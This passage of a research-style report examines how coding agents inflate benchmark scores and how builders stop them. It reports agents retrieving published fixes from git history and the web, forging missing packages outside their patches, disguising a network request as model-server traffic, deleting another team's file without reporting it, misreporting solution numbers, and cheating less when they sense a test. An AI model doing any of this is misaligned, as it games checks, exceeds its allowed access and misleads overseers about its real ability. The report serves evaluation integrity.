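A model can pass some broken tasks without copying the fix. When OpenAI published its audit, the best frontier score on the public tasks was 80.3%. That model failed fewer than 20% of the tasks, so if about 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed the missing detail from the surrounding code, remembered it from training or looked it up. On tasks with weak tests, an incomplete solution would have passed.

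Dan and colleagues also found 34 tasks with tests that checked too little and 22 with instructions that revealed too much, and these flaws raise the strict score. In another Flipt task, the tests covered only the error handling of a new storage feature, so code that never stored anything could pass. Opus 4.8's 73.0% may include a few passes that result from such flaws, although fewer tasks have them than have missing or contradictory requirements.

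Dan and colleagues did not include Opus 4.8 in their main results, so its score on the repaired tasks is unknown, but it would probably be well above 73.0%. The fall from open to closed access would probably be smaller than 14 points, because the repaired instructions contain details that an agent could previously get only from the developers' code.

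## Whether more capable models look up answers more often

Jain concludes from Cursor's experiment that newer, more sophisticated models hack coding benchmarks far more often than older ones. If that is generally true, each new generation inflates its scores more than the last, and leaderboards based on open access exaggerate progress. The three versions of Claude Opus that Cursor tested fit this pattern. Models from other companies fit it less well, and most results for models released after Opus 4.8 suggest the opposite.

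### The gap by model and effort setting

Jain's evidence is the gap between a model's scores in the standard and strict harnesses. At maximum effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, the gap was 0.3 points for Opus 4.6, 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. For OpenAI's models it stayed between 1.1 and 3.8, and Jain treats them as an exception. Cursor's results give these gaps, in points ("xhigh" is the setting just below "max"):

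| Model | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.9 | – | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 3.5 | 3.8 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | – |

Each gap has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 7 points, so we can learn little from comparing two neighbouring cells. But Opus 4.8 has a larger gap than Opus 4.7 at all five settings, which would happen about one time in 32 if the two models' true gaps were equal. SWE-bench Pro has more tasks and shows a clearer contrast, with a gap of under 1 point for Opus 4.6 and 14.1 points for Opus 4.8. The rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is therefore real, at least in Cursor's setup.

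For Opus 4.8, the gap shrank from 5.2 points at low effort to 3.8 at high, then jumped to 8.2 and 9.1 at the top two settings. Noise could explain the dip. The jump might have a real cause, because a larger budget could have the same effect as Cursor's instruction to keep working without stopping, which led to more attempts to look up the answer. Opus 4.7 shows a weaker version of the same pattern.

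Other research also finds only a weak link with effort. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight situations where they can score well by doing something their users don't want. In one, a file of instructions is empty, and the model can invent an answer instead of reporting the problem. All six models tested at different effort levels cheated more overall at high effort than at low. But the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model cheated less at high effort in at least one situation.

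Capability also may not drive the gap. The strict score is a reasonable measure of what a model can do without published fixes, and Composer 2.5 has the lowest strict score of all 18 entries in Cursor's results but the third-largest gap, at 7.5 points. Opus 4.8 at low effort had a lower strict score than Opus 4.6 at max effort (74.4% versus 76.1%), but it gained 5.2 points from open access while Opus 4.6 gained 0.3. GPT-5.5 had similar strict scores to the older GPT-5.4 and slightly smaller gaps. These differences are small enough that chance could affect them, but together they suggest that who trained a model, and how, matters at least as much as its capability.

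Jain's wording, "far more common", also goes beyond the evidence. A gap shows how much a model gained from open access, but Cursor counted retrievals only for Opus 4.8 at max. Opus 4.6 may have searched often and gained little. Opus 4.6 did cheat in other tests. Datacurve's judge flagged more than 12% of its runs on SWE-bench Pro, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that it tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, according to Rogero.

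Rogero's survey describes the overall evidence on capability as mixed. ImpossibleBench, in which the tests contradict the instructions, found that more capable models cheated more, except for Claude models. Cursor found the same trend, except for GPT models. SpecBench, which compares an agent's results on visible tests with its results on hidden ones, found less reward hacking by more capable models. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on the same set of software tasks. That fits poorly with the small gaps Cursor found for GPT models. Because the exceptions change from test to test, capability probably doesn't explain the trend.

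### Retrieval as a learned habit

Gui proposes a different explanation, that searching for the fix is "a *learned shortcut*" rather than a sign of intelligence. AI companies train coding models on tasks built much like those in SWE-bench Pro. If a model happens to find the fix in leftover commits and passes, training makes it more likely to run the same commands on the next task, whether or not it could have written the fix itself. After enough training, the model may search for later commits even where none exist.

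If Gui is right, a company could remove the leaks from its training tasks and train a stronger model that searches less. Under Jain's account, we should expect stronger models to search more whatever the company does.

There is some direct evidence from training. According to Rogero, the Qwen Team blocked certain GitHub actions while training Qwen3-Coder-Next, and the agents tried to get round the block with other commands. Rogero also reproduces the team's graph of SWE-bench Verified scores during training, with and without a program that blocks reward hacking, as evidence that successful cheating reinforces itself.

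Gui cites two reports from 2026 that may bear on this, though neither proves where the habit comes from. One is *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* by Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Gui lists it among reports of agents finding fixes in later commits and on the web. The other is a post by the evaluation company Vals AI, headlined "Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer". MiMo is a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi. If Xiaomi trained the model on these tasks, they are the kind of environment that Gui's explanation requires.

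Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, including DeepSeek V3 and R1. The second model in each pair was made by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning. It cheated more in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. On average, cheating rose by 43% in situations without coding and by 301%, to about four times the original rate, in those with coding. All these models had trained on maths and coding problems, so the larger rise in coding is what one would expect if they had learned to cheat during that training.

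The comparison doesn't fully separate habit from ability, because the same training also made the models better at the tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated situations to cheat.

A cleaner test is to reward cheating on purpose and see whether models then cheat on other tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on coding environments with exploitable flaws. Both models reliably learned to reward hack, and also did so in environments with a different structure. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, however, had more trouble than it expected getting models to learn reward hacking from about 750 coding problems. EleutherAI suspects in *Investigating reward hacking* that this is because Qwen 3 models tend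 not to generalize reward hacking from one problem to another. GPT-OSS models generalized much more readily. Leaky training tasks could therefore affect two companies' models quite differently.

*Shortcutting the Fix*, by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, has the best evidence that models search where searching doesn't help. They ran three open models in containers without later commits and had a panel of three AI judges look for shortcuts, including the use of remembered code. These are the results on SWE-bench Multilingual with an ordinary prompt:

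| Model | Runs with an attempt, network open | Runs with an attempt, network closed | Fall in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7% | 58.7% | 9.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7% | 83.3% | 12.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1% | 91.0% | 12.7 |

Closing the network lowered the scores but barely changed how often the models tried to look up answers. On DeepSWE, a benchmark with original tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried in 57% and 74% of runs with the network closed, and the judges found no successes. Trying this often without success looks more like habit than resourcefulness, though failed attempts alone don't prove a habit, since a persistent agent might try an unlikely approach when it is stuck.

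The same results count against ranking models by capability. Each of the three models lost more points than Opus 4.8 at max on the same benchmark, although all three scored lower than Opus 4.8 without web access. The comparison is rough because the harness and prompt were different. The order of the models also changes between benchmarks, with DeepSeek making the fewest attempts on SWE-bench Multilingual and the most on DeepSWE.

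### An experiment in which Opus 4.8 did not search

Gui's experiment, from November 2026, appears to contradict Cursor's directly. It uses 20 difficult tasks, none from a public benchmark, based on three large projects: the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and LLVM (a collection of tools for building compilers). Gui closed the network, removed the later commits, and ran nine models three times on each task. Since the models had no answer to find, Gui counted their attempts to look for one.

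The only suspicious pattern Opus 4.8 showed across all 60 runs was listing the installed packages in the build-script task. Every other model did this too, and Gui counts it as ordinary work. Gui concludes that the problem in earlier reports about Claude models has been "resolved in recent Claude models".

Nearly all the other models searched for the fix. On the nine FFmpeg and LLVM tasks other than the build script, the number of tasks with at least one attempt was:

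| Model | Tasks with an attempt, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 |

Kimi K3 searched more than the older Kimi K2.7, which fits Jain's claim, but GLM-5.3 searched less than its smaller Flash version. Gui says the paper does not rank the models, and nine tasks would be too few to rank them. More models tended to attempt searches on harder tasks, and agents usually tried to solve a task honestly first and searched once they got stuck.

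Cursor's auditor found upstream lookups in 57% of Opus 4.8's runs. If the model had been just as likely to try a lookup on each of Gui's 20 tasks, the chance of no attempts at all would be 0.43²⁰, or less than one in ten million, so luck can't explain the different results. The model's ability and training can't explain them either, because both experiments used Opus 4.8. The cause must be one or more of the several conditions that differed between the experiments.

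The closed network, the most obvious difference, doesn't explain much on its own. Agents couldn't fetch a fix, but they could still try, and Gui counts failed downloads as attempts. The three models in *Shortcutting the Fix* tried about as often with the network closed as with it open. Opus 4.8 might give up on the web sooner than they do, but it would normally have to try once to learn that the network is closed.

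Read-only mode seems more important. Gui's agents could read the code but not change it, and they finished with a plan or a proposed patch. An agent that can't edit the code can't test its own fix and see it fail, so it has fewer chances to get stuck. Cursor's agents could edit, test and fail repeatedly. But the other models also searched in read-only mode, so it could explain the result only if Opus 4.8's searching depends more on failed tests than theirs does.

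The tasks also differ. An agent working on a GitHub project can often get the merged change with one request, as in Cursor's Apache Druid example. Linux developers mostly exchange patches by e-mail, which makes a particular fix harder to find. Some of Gui's tasks need only a small change, such as correcting an e-mail address in a copyright notice, though models had uneven results on all of them.

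The prompt and the effort setting may also matter. Cursor's headline result comes from maximum effort, at which Opus 4.8 had its largest gap. Gui's prompt encourages step-by-step reasoning and the use of tools, and the paper gives no effort setting for Opus 4.8. A change in wording can have an effect of this size. When the NVIDIA researchers told their three models to construct a solution independently, attempts to look up answers on SWE-bench Multilingual fell from between 59% and 91% of runs to between 9% and 14%. Such instructions can also have the opposite effect. Rogero reproduces a METR test from 2025 in which a model reward hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt and 95% of the time when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

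The most plausible reading is that Opus 4.8 looks up answers under some conditions, probably including high effort, pressure to continue and an open network, and rarely under others. If so, Gui's "resolved" is too strong, and 57% is a poor estimate of how often the model looks up answers in general. Cursor could narrow this down by counting how often Opus 4.8 tried to reach GitHub in its strict runs. If the model kept trying, something other than the closed network stopped it in Gui's experiment.

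### Newer models, up to December 2026

Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 but looked up answers far less often in the one comparable test. Dan and colleagues ran Opus 5 on their 642 revised tasks with network access. The agent contacted a code host such as GitHub in 32 runs (5.0%), and in 25 of those it downloaded the repository it was supposed to repair. Even if it looked up the answer in all 32 runs, that rate is less than a tenth of what Cursor found for Opus 4.8.

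Some of that difference probably comes from the repaired instructions, which give an agent less reason to look up answers. Opus 5 also has little need to search, since it solves almost all of the tasks without internet access. If agents search mainly when they are stuck, greater capability could both increase and reduce retrieval, because a more capable model is better at finding answers but needs them less often. Need doesn't fully explain retrieval by Opus 4.8, though, since it could apparently write about seven in ten of the fixes it retrieved.

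The broadest recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company that launched a public record of safety tests on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a reward hacking benchmark with results for 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA gives the figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash:

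| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the most capable models. Both Gemini 4 models in the table cheated much less than the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. We would expect roughly the opposite if reward hacking simply increased with capability.

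But the benchmark covers cheating in general, and a low score on it doesn't show that a model would avoid looking up a published fix. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An agent could avoid all such behaviour and still see nothing wrong with reading a merged pull request.

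### Whether a low cheating rate can be trusted

In the subtitle of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) asks whether Gray Swan's results mean "the end of reward hacking". One reason for doubt is that a model could learn to cheat less where someone might notice, while still pursuing a high score just as strongly. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied this problem in July 2026.

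*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to observe when the grader rewards what the developers intend, because seeking a good grade and following the developers' intentions then produce the same behaviour. The researchers therefore used invented documents to train one copy of a model to believe that the grader rewards honesty, and another to believe that it rewards finishing the task by any means. The more the copies then differ in behaviour, the more reward-seeking the model is.

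They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, so the difference between the two rates grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

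The late version that believed its grader rewarded honesty kept its promise more often than either copy of the early version. Testing it only with that kind of grader would have shown an improvement, although the model had become much more reward-seeking. Gray Swan's low rates could likewise come from models that have learned that graders now look for cheating. The paper also mentions that early training versions of Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their output accordingly.

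This shows that visible cheating can fall while reward-seeking grows, but not that this happened in GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2. The main results come from a single, much older model without the safety training that released models get, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Højmark and colleagues do not expect standard alignment training to solve the problem, because a competent reward-seeker may score as well as a model with the right aims, but they didn't test this argument on current models.

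In the more recent *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. So Fable 5.2 cheats less when it is told that it is in a test, and if it detects that Gray Swan's scenarios are tests, its 4.1% rate in them may be lower than its rate in real work.

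The post calls its results very tentative, and they come from one task and a couple of days' work. On a larger set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, and in most of those environments Fable 5.2 almost never cheated. Gray Swan reports the same rate for both models, which shows how much these percentages depend on the scenarios. peralice also looked more closely at runs that had seemed honest and found that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers its solutions used.

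Anthropic's own checks suggest that models are becoming more aware of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's transcripts from an automated audit, a judge with access to its internal states concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, the card has little information on whether those choices made the model behave better or worse, so nobody can use the figures to correct a cheating rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its own tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

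The open-network runs of Opus 5 offer a partial check. Opus 5 rarely contacted a code host, which is mildly reassuring because a model optimizing only to pass would lose nothing by copying the fix. But it had little to gain from copying, and it may have inferred that somebody would read the trajectory. With the network closed, it also took a different shortcut. It couldn't download a software package it needed, so it forged a version outside its patch, and the solution passed when Dan and colleagues graded it in the agent's own container.

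## How benchmarks can stop agents from retrieving answers

Opus 5 forged its missing package in a test where Dan and colleagues had already removed the later commits from the container and blocked network access. No single protection blocks every way of passing without doing the work, so benchmark builders usually combine several.

### Removing the repository's history

Before the agent starts in the strict harness, Cursor deletes the folder where git keeps its data and creates a new repository with the current files as its only commit. According to Jain, Cursor restores the original history for grading so that the tests run as usual. Some projects, for example, read their version number from git and could fail without that history.

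Cursor deletes everything, so it doesn't have to find each branch, tag and log entry that leads to a later commit. The agent also loses the earlier commits, but this probably has little effect on scores for these tasks, since Opus 4.6's score fell by less than 1 point under Cursor's restrictions.

SWE-bench's maintainers removed only the later commits, and after their first repair they needed a second clean-up in early 2026 (pull request 533). Superconductor's *preventing agent cheating* describes how the software company repaired its own benchmark. The company kept the current branch and everything before the base commit. It then removed all other branches, tags and links to servers, cleared the reflog (git's record of where branches previously pointed), and deleted all commits that were no longer reachable. Its agents can still compare versions, make commits and read the earlier history.

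In the benchmark *SWE-sweep* (2026), agents have to fix all the bugs in a whole project. A later version of the project would reveal all the fixes at once, so the agents get neither git history nor internet access.

Builders also need a way to check that a removal has worked. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, followed three repairs at Scale AI, two of them on SWE-bench Pro tasks. In a task from Ansible, a program for managing servers, an agent had listed the full history, found the developers' fix and read it. After the repair, the same command failed, and agents solved the task in new runs without looking up the fix. The task's settings also named the commit with the fix, but the harness never used that field, so editing it would have looked like a repair without changing anything.

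The other SWE-bench Pro repair seemed to work at first, because the recorded command no longer returned the fix. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the container, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. Luo and colleagues deleted the copy and ran the task again with two models. Neither model reached the protected material in any attempt, and one attempt passed legitimately. They conclude that builders should run new agents on a repaired task as well as repeating the old exploit, which tests only a known route. Three repairs are a small sample, but one failure is enough to show that repeating the old exploit can miss another route.

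### Restricting the network

A benchmark builder can block particular websites and leave the rest of the web open. Zheng and colleagues block code hosts in SWE-Bench Pro Verified, and Superconductor blocks GitHub's main addresses and the storage server behind them. Agents can still read documentation hosted elsewhere, which keeps the test closer to ordinary work. But the builder has to think of every site that might have a copy of the answer.

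Luo and colleagues had this problem with a task from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. The agent has to reconstruct a digital description of an industrial robot from files that show its shape. Three models found a published description, each in a different online repository, so blocking the addresses they had used would not have been enough. Luo and colleagues cut off all outside access instead. Each model then made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed. The task can therefore be solved without looking up the answer, but it is much harder than it seemed from the original passes.

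Cursor blocks internet access except to an approved list of package registries. Agents can still install the libraries they need, but they can sometimes also install a newer release of the program they are supposed to repair. The instructions for the judges in *Shortcutting the Fix* list this kind of download as an example of cheating.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 has the strictest rule, which lets the agent's container reach only the server that runs the model. Dan and colleagues open the network to set up the container, close it while the agent works, and reopen it for grading. They also had to switch off the web tools in some harnesses, because these tools run outside the container, where the network block doesn't apply. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model's server, but the block stopped it.

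Under this rule, builders have to install everything the agent will need in advance, and the agent can't read manuals online. These limits seem acceptable for SWE-bench Pro, since at least one frontier system solved each revised task without the web. They could be too strict for tasks whose instructions link to a discussion or a screenshot.

Many other benchmarks don't enforce any rule on web access. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* reviewed how such benchmarks handle it and found none that blocked the network itself. PatchAgent and Agentless keep agents off the web by limiting the steps they can take. SWE-bench and Multi-SWE-bench leave the decision to whoever builds the harness, and containers in SEC-bench, a security benchmark, allow outgoing connections by default. Two teams could therefore follow the same benchmark's rules even if only one team's agent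 could reach the answers.

### Grading in a clean copy of the container

After Dan and colleagues closed the network, some agents that couldn't download a package built a fake one in the container, outside their patch. The original harness ran the hidden tests in the same container, so changes outside the patch could affect the grade. Gemini forged packages in three tasks, and Opus 5 and another model, Inkling, also forged them. All of these solutions passed in the agents' own containers.

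Dan and colleagues now save the agent's changes to the project as a patch, apply it to a fresh copy of the container and run the tests there. The fake packages weren't in the patches, so the solutions failed. This is correct, because the code would not have worked on a user's computer without the fake packages.

A clean copy can also protect honest agents. In a separate comparison of harnesses, Dan and colleagues graded the work in the agents' own containers. In 13 runs, the grading software crashed because the agent had rebuilt part of the program with a different version of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Those runs counted as failures regardless of the quality of the code. A fresh container would not have included the rebuilt files.

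An agent can still include a forgery in its patch, such as an imitation of a missing library, so Dan and colleagues also inspect the patches. Grading in a clean container doesn't stop agents from retrieving answers either, because a copied fix is part of the patch and passes in any container.

### Reviewing trajectories

Finding copied fixes that get past the other protections requires reading the trajectories. Spot checks can miss rare cases. CAISI searched its runs of 11 models on 40 Cybench hacking puzzles and found four solutions taken from the web, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that reading every trajectory by hand was infeasible, so CAISI had language models read them, using a list of known cheating risks for each benchmark.

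Judge models do best when the evidence is clear. For *Shortcutting the Fix*, two of the researchers labelled 400 runs by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and compared their labels with the majority vote of three judge models. With an ordinary prompt and an open network, the two sets of labels agreed in 93% of runs on whether the agent had successfully used a shortcut. With the network closed, they agreed in only 70%. Most of the successes in that condition involved memory, and it is hard to tell from a trajectory whether a model remembered some code or worked it out. The three judges were also the models that the study tested, so each model helped to judge its own runs.

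Luo and colleagues use a more cautious procedure. A program flags suspicious commands, one judge model labels the run, and a second judge tries to overturn the label. If the two disagree, another model decides. A pass is "unearned" if it doesn't reflect the ability the task is meant to test. An unearned pass is a violation only if the trajectory also shows how the agent got round the task, that it did so knowingly, and that doing so affected the grade or was meant to.

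Reviewers can still disagree about how to apply these definitions. In one task, the agent wrote all seven requested tests, and they worked, but it put them in a new file instead of the existing one. Luo and colleagues call this pass unearned, though not a violation. Another reviewer might call it legitimate despite the misplaced file.

Two of the researchers also labelled 39 trajectories independently and disagreed on five about whether the pass was legitimate. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was low partly because one label was much more common than the other, which lowers kappa even when people mostly agree. The same person gave the harsher verdict in every disagreement. The automated judges gave the same label as both people in all 31 cases where the two had chosen the same detailed label, but those cases were probably easier.

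An audit finds a copied fix only after the run, and the benchmark's builder still has to decide how to score that run. Marking it as a failure is simple, but blocking the route the model used to get the fix and rerunning the task is more informative, since the model may be able to solve the task without help.

### Telling the agent not to look

The simplest remedy is to forbid lookups in the prompt. *Shortcutting the Fix* tested this with three open models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual and the 113 tasks of DeepSWE. The researchers compared two prompts, each with and without network access, and ran each model on every task three times per condition, for almost 15,000 runs.

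The ordinary prompt neither allowed nor forbade looking for a published fix. The explicit prompt added a section asking for an original solution. It told the agent not to open the project's online repository, read commits outside the current branch, search the container for newer code or hidden tests, or reproduce the fix from memory. It also warned that the researchers would discard any solution that broke these rules.

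With the ordinary prompt, the attempts continued after the network was closed, but the mix of sources changed. The judges recorded which sources the agents tried on SWE-bench Multilingual, and a run could include several. Each cell gives the share of runs with the network open, then closed:

| Model | Web | Later commits | Memory | Other places, such as the disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30% → 25% | 34% → 38% | 27% → 44% | 14% → 27% |
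| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65% → 58% | 18% → 31% | 24% → 44% | 20% → 37% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 68% → 66% | 20% → 39% | 33% → 57% | 34% → 55% |

Agents still tried the web almost as often, partly because they had to try it to learn that it was blocked. They also turned more to the other sources. The network block stopped web lookups from succeeding, and searches for later commits never succeeded because there were none. Nearly all the remaining successes came from memory, in 23% to 34% of runs.

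The explicit prompt, which cut attempts on SWE-bench Multilingual to between 9% and 14% of runs, cut them to between 1% and 10% on DeepSWE. Attempts to use the web almost disappeared, even with the network open. The scores on SWE-bench Multilingual changed as follows:

| Model | Ordinary prompt, open | Ordinary prompt, closed | Explicit prompt, open | Explicit prompt, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
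| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 79.0% |

For these models, the instruction lowered the scores by about as much as closing the network did. Once the explicit prompt was in place, closing the network as well made little difference. The rest of the web may have been of little use on these tasks, but the prompt also told agents not to seek outside hints or information of any kind, so they may have avoided ordinary documentation too.

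The explicit prompt's effect on memory is less certain. With the network closed, the judges found that remembered code had helped in about 25% of DeepSeek's runs under the ordinary prompt and 6% under the explicit one. Yet DeepSeek scored slightly higher under the explicit prompt. It may have been able to write those fixes without remembering them. But the judges detect recall mainly from what the model writes about its reasoning, so DeepSeek may also have kept using its memory and stopped mentioning it.

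The judges probably missed some attempts as well. Among the sampled Qwen runs with the explicit prompt and an open network, human reviewers found attempts in 33% and the judges in 21%. Neither figure is a good estimate of the overall rate, because the sample favoured tasks with mixed results, but the reported 14% for Qwen is probably too low. The drop from 90% is still much too large for missed cases to explain.

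It is also unclear how well the prompt would work on other models, since METR's similar request in 2025 failed to reduce cheating. And a test with such a prominent warning can't show how a model behaves when a user gives none. The researchers say that instructions can't replace a properly closed container. Enforcing a rule in software is safer where possible. Dan and colleagues, for instance, replaced a line telling agents not to edit the tests with a grader that undoes such edits.

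### Writing tasks that have no published answer

Epoch AI describes the 113 tasks in Datacurve's DeepSWE as original work on 91 open-source projects that was never submitted to them, so there is no merged fix to find. The handwritten tests check what the program does rather than how the agent wrote it, and the agents have no internet access.

*Shortcutting the Fix* suggests that using tasks with no published fix helps a great deal. With the ordinary prompt and an open network, the judges found that between 3% and 8% of all DeepSWE runs passed the tests with help from a shortcut, compared with 36% to 72% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Some shortcuts remain possible because an agent can still find useful code in a newer version of the project. The judges also credited DeepSeek with successful recall in 24% of its closed-network runs on DeepSWE, which is odd because there was no published fix to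 recall. The model may have remembered related code, or the judges may have been wrong, since they disagreed with one another on about a quarter of those runs.

Outsiders can also check DeepSWE. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* lists a licence that allows reuse and more than 36,000 published results for individual tasks. The package on Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page contains the tests and a reference solution, which the harness hides from the agent during a run. Publishing these lets others examine the grading, but it also makes the solutions public, so test runs still need a closed network and future models may see the solutions in training.

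CursorBench avoids that problem by keeping its tasks private. Jain argues that this lets agents use the web and other tools as they would at work. But outsiders can't check the tasks, for instance for overlap with the data Cursor uses to train its own models. Epoch AI lists CursorBench scores, but it takes them from Cursor's leaderboard, so this isn't an independent check.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a private benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading covers whether the code works and whether the developers would accept it. Opus 4.8 had the highest score in June 2026, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

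Keeping tasks private doesn't guarantee that the answers are private. Lu and colleagues say that the developers chose tasks partly from chains of pull requests, so some of the relevant code may be public even though the instructions are not, and an agent with web access might find it.

The one task they explain in detail shows why outside checking would be useful. The agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output is the same, but the solution fails because the developers require the whole message to go through the new function. The rule makes sense because someone could later change where the function sends its output. Still, another experienced developer might accept the code and ask for a small change, and outsiders can't see how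 many of the other 149 tasks depend on such judgements.

Cognition also advertises that its benchmark has an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-bench Pro, meaning that it accepts fewer wrong solutions. Later, the announcement applies the 81% to all misclassifications, which would also include correct solutions that the benchmark rejects. Outsiders can't test either claim without the tasks.

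Cursor and Cognition sell coding agents, and Datacurve sells training data to AI developers. In *DeepSWE*, a talk for Datacurve, Shi (2026) presents the original tasks and isolated containers as the benchmark's main strengths. The companies' commercial interests make outside checks more important, though they don't make the benchmarks wrong. OpenAI and Scale AI found the many broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because they could read them. A private benchmark could have just as many without anyone outside the company knowing. The company could reduce this risk by letting an independent reviewer inspect the tasks, or by publishing old tasks once it has replaced them.

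### What to report with a score

A benchmark score is hard to interpret without the conditions of the test. A report should at least give the rules on network access, how much of the repository's history the agent could read, the prompt, the effort setting, the harness and the number of runs averaged. Dan and colleagues report results for each combination of model, effort setting and harness, because all three can change the score. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* found that different harness settings can change the share of attacks stopped by a repair by up to 20%, so two studies can get quite different results without either being wrong.

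Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks, but had trouble comparing models because the runs didn't all have the same access to the history and the network. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The newest models may look for answers less, but Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better behaviour because of the differences in access.

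They also recommend publishing, alongside the score, the share of passes that an audit found to be unearned. CAISI encourages evaluators to explain how they reviewed the trajectories. This would help readers judge that share, because two evaluators who define an unearned pass differently could publish very different figures for the same runs.

A closed test alone is not enough for a benchmark that is meant to measure web use. *BeyondSWE*, whose tasks often need outside knowledge, therefore includes a version of the agent with controlled search to show when searching helps. The same approach would suit other coding benchmarks, with separate scores for open and closed access. Cursor would then report the result behind the 14% headline as two scores for Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, 87.1% with the web and the full commit history available and 73.0% with a single commit and access only to package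 registries. It would also give the prompt and the number of runs, which Jain's post leaves out.
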